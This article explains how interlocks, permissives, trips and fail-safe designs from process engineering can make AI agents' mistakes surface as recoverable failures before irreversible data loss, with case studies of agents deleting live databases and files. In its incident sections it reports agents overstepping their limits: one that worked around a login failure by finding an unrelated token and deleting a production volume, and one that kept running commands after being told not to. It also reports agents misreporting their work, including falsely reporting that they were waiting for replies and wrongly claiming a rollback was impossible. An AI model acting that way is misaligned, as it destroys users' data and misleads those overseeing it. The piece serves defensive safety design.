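# Interlocks for AI agents: making recoverable failures come before irreversible loss

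## What interlocks, loud failures and irreversible loss are

An interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops an operation when a stated condition does not hold. Chemical plants, boilers and particle accelerators use interlocks so that a mistake keeps a valve closed or shuts down a machine before it can cause an explosion or an injury. AI agents raise a related problem. They are AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions on outside systems, such as databases, cloud accounts and laboratory equipment. The problem is how to arrange those systems so that an agent's mistake causes a visible, repairable failure before it causes permanent loss.

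In a hypothetical case, a small company tells an agent to clean its test database, a practice copy full of made-up orders. The agent's password also opens the live database, which holds real orders. Partway through, the agent misreads a configuration file and sends its delete command to the live server.

Suppose the live server accepts connections only from the web shop's own machines. It rejects the agent's connection with an error that includes the server's name. The agent stops and reports the error, an engineer corrects the address, and the test database cleanup finishes half an hour late.

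Now suppose the live server accepts the password. The deletion finishes within seconds and returns a success message. The agent reports that the clean-up is complete, and nobody notices a problem until a customer cannot find an order the next morning. The engineer restores the latest nightly backup, but every order placed between that backup and the deletion is gone.

The agent makes the same mistake both times, but the outcome depends on which machines the company had earlier allowed to connect to the live server. The bad version has a real parallel. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

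### Agents, environments and tool calls

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and tracks progress. The *environment* is everything else the agent can reach, such as files, databases, payment services, other people's inboxes or a laboratory pump.

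An agent acts on its environment through *tool calls*, each of which is a request to an outside system, such as a file edit, a database command or a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema that lists the inputs it expects. The harness sends the request and the outside system returns a result. If the call fails, the result carries an error flag and a description, which the harness should pass on to the model so that it can correct itself. The refused connection in the invented case could reach the agent this way.

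The distinction between agent and environment matters because restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its changes to the environment. Developers can restore a saved checkpoint of an agent's plan and notes after an error, but any rows the agent deleted stay deleted. Wang and colleagues add that in current checkpoint frameworks, a restored agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A reader can notice a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it before anything outside the conversation changes, whereas an agent's wrong call has already changed a record by the time anyone reads about it.

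### Interlocks, permissives and trips

*Difference between Permissive and interlock*, a forum answer for instrument technicians, explains the two terms using a gas compressor that needs enough pressure on its suction side, where the gas enters. If adequate suction pressure is a *permissive*, the compressor cannot start without it, but a later fall in pressure does not stop the machine. If it is an *interlock*, the compressor also stops whenever the pressure drops below a set value, and the operator must satisfy all the permissives again before restarting it.

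A *trip* is an automatic stop that moves a running process to a safe state. Control Global's *The Safety Instrumented Function* gives the example of a furnace whose tubes could rupture from heat. When the temperature reading climbs too high, the trip cuts off the fuel.

Industries define "interlock" differently. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, uses "interlock" only for protection that prevents a hazardous action and resets itself, and "trip" for protection that acts on a running process and normally needs a person to reset it. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, a chemical engineers' reference, defines an interlock system more broadly, as one that detects abnormal conditions or steps in the wrong sequence, then halts the action or starts a correction. The IADC Lexicon's *Interlock*, taken from an oil-drilling standard, defines the term only by order,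 with one function a prerequisite for another. NFPA (2017), the fire protection association behind the main US boiler code, revised passages of that code to fit new definitions of all three terms. The broad sense is the useful one for agents because it covers both permissives and trips.

A permissive can prevent much worse than a damaged compressor. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, describes a reactor in which operators heat a liquid hydrocarbon, then blow in air to oxidise it. If the air enters too early, the oxygen bubbles through the cool liquid without reacting and forms a flammable mixture in the vapour line, which often leads straight to a source of ignition. A temperature permissive keeps the air valve shut until the liquid is hot enough. Kenexis notes that the valve is already closed, so nothing has to move for the protection to work, whereas a trip needs a valve that closes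 on command.

The same difference applies to software. Refusing a deletion leaves the database unchanged, while halting one midway may leave the data partly deleted. For the invented company, a permissive might be a rule that the server runs a bulk deletion only after confirming a recent backup. A trip might be a monitor that revokes the agent's password once a job deletes more rows than the task could need.

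Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, which is close to a permissive. It is a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and sends the agent to get it. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why before it calls the payroll tool, which needs those details.

A permissive checks once, so it offers no protection if someone later repoints a server name from the test machine to the live one. A trip keeps checking, but it has to act within the *process safety time*. The industrial automation firm ABB defines this in its *Functional safety jargon buster* as the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that will follow if the protection does not act. With agents this interval can be very short. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported a deletion that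 took nine seconds, which is too little time for an engineer to read a log, understand it and intervene.

### Loud and silent failures

Functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with protective equipment, classifies failures by how they are discovered. In ABB's glossary, an *overt* failure is apparent when it happens, and a *detected* failure stays hidden until a test or check finds it. Both are *revealed*. An *unrevealed* failure is one that no test, inspection or normal operation has yet exposed. For example, a shutdown valve that has stuck open looks just like a working one, so operators discover the fault only in a proof test or when they need the valve to close.

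A *loud failure* is a revealed failure that comes to light when it happens and either halts the work or alerts someone who can act. A *silent failure* stays hidden until something later depends on it.

The stricter standard is needed because evidence in a log doesn't make a failure loud if no agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages come from a single AI annotator's reading of each run, and they may not carry over to agents that manage databases, because most of the runs came from agents answering research questions.

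Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account back would have been easy, but nobody did it.

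How loud a failure is and whether anyone can repair it are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | The live server refuses the agent's connection, and the agent stops with an error. | An agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong client, who replies within a minute. |
| **Silent** | An agent renames an account and carries on, and nobody notices. | An agent thins out an archive that nobody opens until an audit two years later, after the last backup has expired. |

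A recoverable failure can become irreversible over time. ABB's glossary divides the time to restoration into four parts: detecting the failure, waiting for the repair to start, repairing, and returning the system to service. If the failure is silent, the first part can last indefinitely. If a company keeps backups for thirty days, a wrong deletion discovered on day thirty-one has become irreversible, even though nobody did anything more to the data.

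Interlocks need to be loud too. According to HSE, a protection system should indicate both that it was called on to act and that it completed the necessary action. If a database server quietly discarded a forbidden delete command, it would protect the data, but the agent would go on working as if the rows were gone.

### Irreversible for whom, and by when

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites a definition from research on automated planning: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Later work in planning and machine learning treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

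To be useful in practice, the definition also needs to specify who carries out the sequence, with what means, by when and at what cost. In the earlier example of the deleted live database, the agent cannot restore the data because its password gives no access to the backups. The engineer can restore it, but only to the last nightly copy. The cloud provider might hold a later snapshot for a week before its own systems erase it. After that, the missing orders survive only in customers' confirmation emails. Clerks could retype them over a month or two, but that would cost more than the orders were worth. The loss is therefore irreversible for the agent immediately, partly irreversible for the engineer, and irreversible for everyone after a week in any sense that matters to the business.

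An *irreversible loss* is harm that no available means can undo within an acceptable time and cost. A deadline alone can make a loss irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, and with it months of work. Even if all the raw footage survived, editors could not repeat months of work in the weeks left before release.

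Preparation can make some otherwise irreversible losses recoverable. *Parallax* (2026), a design for running agents safely, has the system take a snapshot of a file or database before any destructive change, which makes most local damage repairable. Snapshots can only restore what the operator controls, so they cannot recall a sent email or a published message. In such cases people use *compensation*, a later action that offsets the earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. A refund compensates for a wrong charge, though the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. A task's *point of no return* is the first step whose effects nobody can undo.

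### The design aim

For each foreseeable error, some recoverable and visible failure should lie on every path to the irreversible step.

One way to check an arrangement against this aim is to draw a graph with a point for each state of the system and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. The arrangement meets the aim if every path from the error to the loss passes through a loud failure that someone can repair. In graph theory, these failures form a *cut* between the error and the loss.

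Covering "every path" is the hard part. The refused connection blocks only the route through the database server. If the agent's credentials also open the cloud provider's control panel, the agent can delete the whole server from there without triggering the refusal. The interlock's own action must be "recoverable" too. According to ABB's glossary, a spurious trip, one that happens without need, may be safe for one function and dangerous for another. Stopping in the middle of a data transfer can also do damage.

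The aim does not require the agent to make fewer mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

that is, one minus the probability that the agent breaks a constraint times the average severity when it does. Better models may lower the probability. A well-arranged environment lowers the severity, since an error that ends in a refusal costs little. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average, on the ground that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average.

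Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists irreversible actions taken without meaningful human review among the hazards of agents. It suggests controlling such actions with approval gates, which are permissives whose condition is a person's consent.

No real system always makes a recoverable failure come before an irreversible loss. People cannot guard against errors they did not foresee or routes to loss they did not know existed. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so preventing loss depends on the checks before them, and those checks sometimes fail. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten when it is needed, and perhaps one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios and seven families of models,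 Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that enforced preconditions blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still went through. Plant engineers accept that some risk will remain and ask whether it is tolerable, so they give each protection layer a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not act when needed.

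## How agents have destroyed data: the order of events in recorded incidents

Published accounts of agents destroying data come mostly from the people who lost it. Several are detailed enough to reconstruct the order of events: the task, the first sign of trouble, the step that destroyed the data and what survived. In the best-documented case, the agent first met a harmless failure and worked around it. In three others, no reported failure preceded the deletion.

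### PocketOS: a failed login, then a deleted database

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the loss to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

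The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when its login details did not match what the system expected. The data was still intact, and a person could probably have sorted out the login. The agent instead decided to clear the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and the API required no confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

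The nine seconds reported in headlines cover only the last step. Crane does not say how long passed between the mismatch and the delete command, but the agent had time to search files for a token. An alert at the mismatch would have given somebody longer than nine seconds to step in. Only the agent saw the mismatch, and it carried on, so the failure was not loud even though it was detected at once.

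When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since the model composed it after the event. The reply also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's published instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules. If so, a written prohibition was in place and did not prevent the deletion.

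Typed orders can fail in the same way. Crane cites a Cursor incident from December 2025 in which a user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent. A typed order is a poor substitute for a trip because it works only if the agent and its harness follow it.

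### Whose token it was, and what came back

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and adds that the token gave access to the customer's whole account.

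The two sides disagree about how avoidable that was. Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gives full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Narrower tokens did exist, but Abdelwahab describes none that would let its holder change domains but not delete volumes. The only finer permissions in the list belong to a separate login system for outside apps. If Crane's domains pointed to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could well have been used to delete the live database too.

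Early reports also got the recovery wrong. When Crane wrote about the deletion more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could restore anything. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* therefore reported that months of data were gone.

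On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Crane confirmed the recovery himself, and he had just publicly attacked the company and called in lawyers.

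Abdelwahab explains that the delete command also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copies Railway's engineers used. The loss looked permanent to Crane all weekend, although Railway could reverse it.

Not every record includes the correction. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-summarized entry in an international incident monitor, still lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss". A tally of permanent losses based on such entries would wrongly include this incident.

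Railway's support staff had seen the same hazard eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer's thread on Railway's support forum, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were assigned to the same location. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one volume with the same API command, but chose the one with the live data. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's system later closed the thread as solved because there were no further replies.

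The post mentions no AI agent, but the order of events is close to that at PocketOS, with a start-up failure in place of the credential mismatch. Unlike at PocketOS, the failure reached a person, but the data was still lost because that person chose an irreversible repair. A loud failure protects data only if the person or agent responding to it cannot easily do something worse.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same two-day delay as the dashboard. A reply to sungkhum in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on the same forum, confirms the change.

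### Deletions with no earlier warning

In July 2026 a developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. According to Antipov, who cites the developer's Reddit post, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. Prisma's "migrate diff" command can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and then rebuilds by replaying the project's recorded changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied the live database. Antipov mentions no error or refusal beforehand. The name "migrate diff" suggests a comparison, so a person who had to approve the command might easily have said yes.

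A few minutes later the agent, which had been reporting routine progress, wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then admitted that it had destroyed the database. The episode lasted about ten minutes. The reset affected all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the recorded changes were out of date and did not include them. This gap already existed, but nobody noticed it until Prisma rebuilt the database from those records. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and fill it with data again.

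The fastest reported destruction of files came in September. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that 48,218 files were destroyed in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second, citing a Reddit post that has since disappeared. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy and leave the original alone.

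Cross blames a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder in one place open onto files stored in another. A path that seems to be inside the test copy can therefore lead to the originals. If Cross is right, the developer's instruction was clear and the agent could have been trying to follow it, but the path didn't show where the files really were. A program that resolved each path to its true location before deleting anything could have blocked the deletion. Nobody has independently verified this explanation, and outsiders have little left to check because the post is gone.

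There is better evidence for William Baude's case, but not for its cause. Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a Saudi newspaper's summary of his 5 November post on X, says he returned to a message in which Claude admitted deleting files it had not restored. They included his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, and had not finished the edits.

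Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, an online storage service. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* also reported the recovery. Cross notes that neither the model nor how it accessed his files is public. The agent may have misread the request, a file-handling tool may have had a bug, or Baude may have granted wider access than he meant to.

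### Which copies survived

| Incident | Time taken | Earlier recoverable failure? | Was it loud? | Did backups share the fate of the data? | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Yes, a credential mismatch | No, only the agent saw it | Yes, as far as the customer could tell; Railway could still restore the data | Apparently everything, within three days |
| Live database used as a scratch copy, July 2026 | About 10 minutes | None known | – | No | Most of it |
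| Files outside a test copy, September 2026 | 103 seconds | None known | – | Yes, the local version history went too | Nothing known |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Within a lunch break | None known | – | No | Everything |

The backups that helped were ones the destructive command could not reach. In the September case, the developer had a version history in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git normally keeps that history in a folder inside the project, so deleting the project also deletes the history unless the developer has sent a copy elsewhere. PocketOS's ordinary backups had the same weakness, because one command could remove the data and hide or destroy its backups.

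Dropbox is a less obvious example because it syncs a folder on a computer with an online copy, so deleting a file on the computer normally deletes it online too. Baude's notes survived because Dropbox also keeps earlier versions for a time, and Cross reports that the agent could not touch those.

In at least two of the four cases, the agent reported the damage itself, which let recovery start the same day. Baude's agent also correctly suggested Dropbox for recovery. But an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's database and told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway, and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the options. If he had believed the agent and given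 up, the loss would have become permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had since added safeguards.

### Why the cases give no rate

The published cases cannot be used to estimate how often a credential mismatch stops an agent, although one failed to do so at PocketOS. A vanished syllabus or a television season wiped weeks before release gets into the news because it makes a good story, but nobody has a reason to post on X about an agent that meets a mismatch, stops and asks for help. The cases also leave out the number of tasks that agents finish without damage, which any rate would need in its denominator.

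All four cases in the table involve Anthropic's models. This does not show that Claude deletes more data than other models, because we lack figures for how many tasks each company's agents perform, and one widely shared story about Claude may prompt reporters to look for more.

The selection also leaves out losses that nobody has noticed, since people can't report them, and these may matter more. In every case here, the owner learned of the damage within hours because a service stopped working, a folder was empty or the agent reported what it had done.

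## How industrial plants make the harmless failure come first

At PocketOS the login failed before the agent deleted anything, but only by luck, and nothing kept the agent from carrying on. Engineers in chemical plants, power stations and weapons laboratories plan for the harmless failure to come first. One method is to order the steps of a job so that if something is wrong, the early steps fail with little harm. Another is to include a part that breaks before the valuable part does.

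### Lighting a burner

Lighting a large burner is dangerous because fuel can enter the furnace without catching fire. According to the N.C. Department of Labor's *Furnace Explosions*, the unburnt fuel can collect and then ignite all at once, often with more force than the combustion chamber can withstand.

NFPA (2018), a revision of the US code for boilers with a single burner, sets a fixed start-up order. For a gas burner it runs roughly like this:

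| Step | What the controls must prove | If they cannot | Unburnt fuel let in by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start check | Main fuel valves shut, no flame at the burner | The start-up goes no further | None |
| Air purge | Fan running, dampers open, airflow at least 70% of the full-load figure | The igniter stays off | None |
| Light-off position | Dampers and fuel control valve at their lighting settings | The igniter stays off | None |
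| Pilot flame | A flame at the igniter within 10 seconds | Master fuel trip | Up to 10 seconds of pilot gas |
| Main flame | A flame at the main burner after at most 10 seconds | Master fuel trip | Up to 10 seconds of main fuel |

A master fuel trip shuts off fuel to the main burner and the igniter, raises an alarm and blows air through the furnace.

The start check also tests the flame detector. If the detector reports a flame before the fuel valves open, either a valve is leaking and the gas is burning, or the detector is stuck. A stuck detector would later report a pilot flame even if the pilot had failed to light, and the main fuel valve would open with nothing to light the gas.

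The purge removes gas that leaked in while the boiler stood idle. NFPA requires four or eight complete changes of air, depending on the type of boiler. The US Coast Guard's rule for ships, eCFR's *Oil-fired main boilers*, requires five. If fresh air mixed perfectly with the old, *n* changes would leave e^−n of the original gas, or 1.8% after four changes, 0.7% after five and 0.03% after eight, but real furnaces have corners that clear more slowly.

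"Proving" a flame means measuring it. For one burner controller, *TM 5-3895-374-24-2*, a US Army maintenance manual, lists a flame signal below 10 as unacceptable and 20 to 80 as normal. The controller uses this signal, rather than its own command to light the pilot, to confirm that the pilot is lit.

A small pilot flame lights the main burner. If the pilot fails to light, the furnace holds at most ten seconds' worth of a small gas supply, which the fan can clear, and the plant loses the time it takes to restart. The main burner lets in far more fuel each second, so ten seconds of unburnt main fuel could wreck the furnace if it ignited. Several faults, such as a badly set damper or a dead flame detector, would keep either burner from starting properly. Lighting the pilot first exposes those faults while there is little fuel to explode. A working pilot also lights the main fuel before it can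 collect. The pilot stage wouldn't reveal a fault in the main burner alone, so the main flame has its own time limit.

The steps must follow the same order whether a person or an automatic system performs them. Older boilers let a trained operator light the burner by hand, but NFPA requires the same interlocks at each step and bars manual systems from new installations. According to Kenexis, permissives almost always guard against a person acting at the wrong moment. Where a mistake could hurt someone, engineers assign the permissive a safety integrity level, a graded target for its reliability.

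### Stops that stay stopped

Some boilers have no pilot and light the main flame directly from a spark. Technical Safety BC's *Hard Light Off Results in Small Explosion in Boiler* (2019) describes one in Delta, British Columbia, that kept locking out for about a week. In a lockout, the controls cut the fuel and prevent the boiler from relighting until somebody resets them. Several technicians attended, and the last adjusted the flame sensor and spark rod, reset the boiler and watched it light normally three times. On the fourth cycle, gas built up before igniting, and the explosion blew off the burner, the access door and the flue. Nobody was hurt, but the boiler was a total loss.

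The investigator could not establish the cause, partly because the contractor had cleared up the scene and removed the boiler. Somebody may have altered a setting, or part of the control system may have failed. The case therefore does not prove that a pilot would have saved the boiler, but it does show how people can fail to learn from a harmless failure. The controls had repeatedly stopped the boiler safely, and each time somebody reset it without finding out why. Weights had fallen off a damper in the flue, which the investigator took as a sign of smaller explosions during these earlier lockouts.

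An interlock *latches* if it stays tripped after the condition that triggered it has cleared. NFPA requires latching for only some shutdowns. An automatic boiler that shuts down because steam pressure is too high may relight by itself once the pressure falls, since high pressure can simply mean that the building needs less steam. But after a lost flame, lost air supply or power failure, the burner must stay off until a trained operator has found and corrected the cause.

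A restart can be more dangerous than the original stop. EPSC's *The Furnace box must be gas free before ignition!* (2021), a safety sheet for process plants, describes a refinery furnace whose gas valve closed very slowly during a trip, so gas built up inside. Operators tried to relight the furnace with a torch, and on the third attempt it exploded and killed two people. Requiring a manual reset doesn't prevent this kind of accident if the person performing it simply tries again without checking that a restart is safe.

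### Which way a valve fails, and how fast

Engineers also choose what a valve does when it loses power or its control signal. On a fuel line, they typically fit a spring that pushes the valve shut and use air pressure or electric current to hold it open, so a power cut closes the valve. The Coast Guard rule requires the fuel supply to a ship's boiler to shut off whenever the boiler's controls lose power.

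This *fail-safe direction* can work even after much else has gone wrong. CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025), from the US Chemical Safety Board, describes a 2020 fire at PBF Energy's Delaware City refinery. An operator who meant to start a flow of nitrogen opened a valve that carried mostly butane, which escaped through six open vents and caught fire. About five minutes later, the valve was so damaged that its spring closed it, cutting off the fuel without anyone giving a command.

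The safe position for a failed valve depends on its job. A valve that supplies cooling water usually has to fail open, and some equipment needs two valves to close together. An earlier volume of CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025) covers a heater at Chevron Phillips's plant in Port Arthur, Texas, in February 2021. The liquid or gas flowing through the heater's tubes also cooled them. During a winter storm the safety system tripped the heater and closed the feed valves, but ice held the fuel valve open. With the feed cut off, the tubes lost that cooling while the burners kept heating them. Some of the tubes burst, and the fire did $5.8 million of damage.

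The same storm had caused the trip and frozen the valve. When the company tested the valve later, in warmer weather, it closed correctly. A test shows that a protective device works in the test conditions, which may differ from those in which people will need it.

A shutoff valve must also close within the process safety time. In February 2023, the fan stopped and the flame went out in a steel company's boiler in Warren, Ohio, but gas kept flowing past that limit. A warning appeared in the control room, but the operator was looking at a different screen. About ten minutes after the flame went out, an instrument inside the boiler ignited the accumulated gas, which CSB estimates at about 28,000 cubic feet.

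The Coast Guard rule requires fuel valves to close within four seconds after the controls detect an unsafe condition. At the Warren boiler's average flow rate, about 190 cubic feet of fuel would have entered in four seconds, less than 1% of the total.

The process safety time was shorter than the ten minutes, because designers have to work from the earliest moment at which harm could occur. The gas could have exploded as soon as it reached a flammable mixture and met a spark, and the plant was lucky that this took so long.

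### Parts that break first

Sequencing works for jobs with steps. For dangers that build up, such as pressure or heat, engineers can add a part that fails at a lower level than the equipment it protects.

The simplest example is a rupture disk, a thin membrane over an opening in a pressure vessel. It bursts at a pressure the vessel can withstand, so the plant loses the disk and whatever escapes but keeps the vessel. The plant then has to stop and fit a new disk, because a burst one cannot close again.

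Some storage tanks use the same idea. The weld that joins the roof to the wall is deliberately weaker than the other welds, so excess pressure tears the roof open and leaves the wall standing. In August 2020, according to the CSB, light crude oil flowed into a tank meant for heavy residue at Chevron's refinery in Pasadena, Texas, and hot material boiled it. The weak seam tore as intended, but metal scraping on metal as it opened probably made a spark, and the escaping vapour caught fire, causing $3.3 million of damage.

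A month later, a tanker truck was taking on diesel inside a building at a Wyoming refinery when its vapour outlet closed. Pressure rose until the truck's relief device opened, saving the tank by releasing flammable vapour into the closed building. The vapour exploded and seriously injured two drivers.

Both protective parts failed in the right order, but people were still harmed and equipment was damaged. A part that fails first has to fail where it does no harm. The designers had judged these failures harmless assuming a tank with no light oil in it and a truck standing in the open air, and those conditions no longer held.

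### Pipes that leak before they break

In a nuclear plant, the early failure can be a leak from a pipe. *Leak-before-break* is the argument that a crack will grow mainly through the pipe's wall, and much less along or around the pipe. Water then escapes while the pipe is still strong, and the plant detects the leak long before the crack is long enough to break the pipe. *Application of Leak-Before-Break to Small Diameter Stainless Steel Piping in PWRs* (2021) presents the argument this way.

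US regulations once required designers to assume that a high-pressure pipe could break completely without warning. According to EPRI (2005), the US power industry's research institute, some plants therefore installed massive restraints and shields around their pipes. These were extremely expensive, and in most cases they made it harder to inspect the welds beside them and find cracks. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rule to let plants use a leak-before-break evaluation instead.

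Analysts following NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* apply a margin of 10 to leak detection. If a plant can detect a leak of one gallon a minute, they calculate whether the pipe would hold with a crack that leaks ten gallons a minute. The margin allows for a detector that is much less sensitive than expected, or a crack that leaks much less than the model predicts.

For the pipes that NRC has examined, simulations support the argument that a leak comes before a rupture. NRC reports in slides on the results that rupture before a leak was extremely unlikely, even when corrosion cracked the metal. No simulated pipe ruptured when the model included leak detection at one gallon a minute. A pipe's process safety time is the interval between a detectable leak and a serious loss of cooling water, which EPRI has since studied, according to NRC's review of that work.

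Other equipment can break without leaking first. In April 2020 a pressure vessel exploded at a paper mill in Jay, Maine, while running at its normal temperature and pressure. A corrosion crack had grown through about 70% of the wall when the remaining metal gave way, so the vessel did not leak before it broke. Inspectors had examined it seven months earlier. CSB puts the damage at $350 million, and the mill, which employed 515 people, closed permanently. Engineers have to demonstrate leak-before-break for a particular material, load and kind of crack, and cannot assume it for metal in general.

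### Weak links and strong links

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, has gone furthest in developing the mathematics of the order in which parts fail. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, by Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, describes a system that must never operate by accident, even in a fire.

In the simplest strong-link/weak-link design, an electrical signal must pass through two devices to set the system off. The *strong link* is a very robust switch that normally blocks the signal and closes only on the intended command. The *weak link*, such as a capacitor that melts, normally lets the signal through, but a fire disables it early and permanently. The system then cannot operate, even if the fire later damages the strong link and lets it close. The system is in danger of going off if the strong link fails while the weak link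 still conducts.

Helton and colleagues point out that "weak link failure" is an odd name for an event that counts as a success. The capacitor is permanently destroyed, but the asset that matters is the guarantee against an accidental operation, and engineers may sacrifice a cheap part to preserve it. An AI agent might similarly cancel a password permanently or destroy a rented server that held only a copy of the data. Both steps are irreversible but leave the original unharmed, so a rule against every irreversible action would forbid some of the best protection.

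### Calculating the chance of the wrong order

The *probability of loss of assured safety* is the chance that the strong link fails first. The name includes "assured" because a system whose strong link has failed first may still not operate, but nobody can guarantee that it won't.

Let F_W(t) be the probability that the weak link has failed by time *t*, and F_S(t) the same for the strong link. If the links fail independently, the probability of loss of assured safety is

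P = ∫ (1 − F_W(t)) dF_S(t).

For each moment of the fire, the formula multiplies the chance that the strong link fails just then by the chance that the weak link is still intact, then adds up the results.

In an invented example, a weak link fails at 400 degrees on average and a strong link at 600. Manufactured parts vary, and each link's failure temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 degrees. If a fire heats both links equally and keeps getting hotter until both have failed, the strong link fails at a temperature 200 degrees higher on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of √(50² + 50²), or about 71. The strong link fails first only if the gap is below zero, which is 2.8 standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 0.2%.

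Now suppose that the strong link sits nearer the fire and always runs 100 degrees hotter. When it reaches 600 degrees, the weak link is only at 500. The average gap shrinks to 100 degrees, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the probability that the strong link fails first rises to about 8%. If the strong link ran 200 degrees hotter, either link would be equally likely to fail first. Only the positions of the links differ among the three cases.

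Even a 5% difference in heating can raise the risk that the strong link fails before the weak one by about half. In an example from Helton and colleagues, the weak link fails somewhere between 200 and 600 degrees and the strong link between 500 and 1,000, with every value in each range equally likely. The strong link heats 5% faster than the weak one, which gives it a 3.7% chance of failing first. With equal heating, the same calculation gives 2.5%.

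The invented 0.2% needs caution because it depends entirely on the extreme ends of the two normal curves. A normal curve never reaches zero, so it allows for parts that fail at physically impossible temperatures. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, warn that they have seen serious errors enter important analyses this way. They recommend cutting the curves off at sensible limits.

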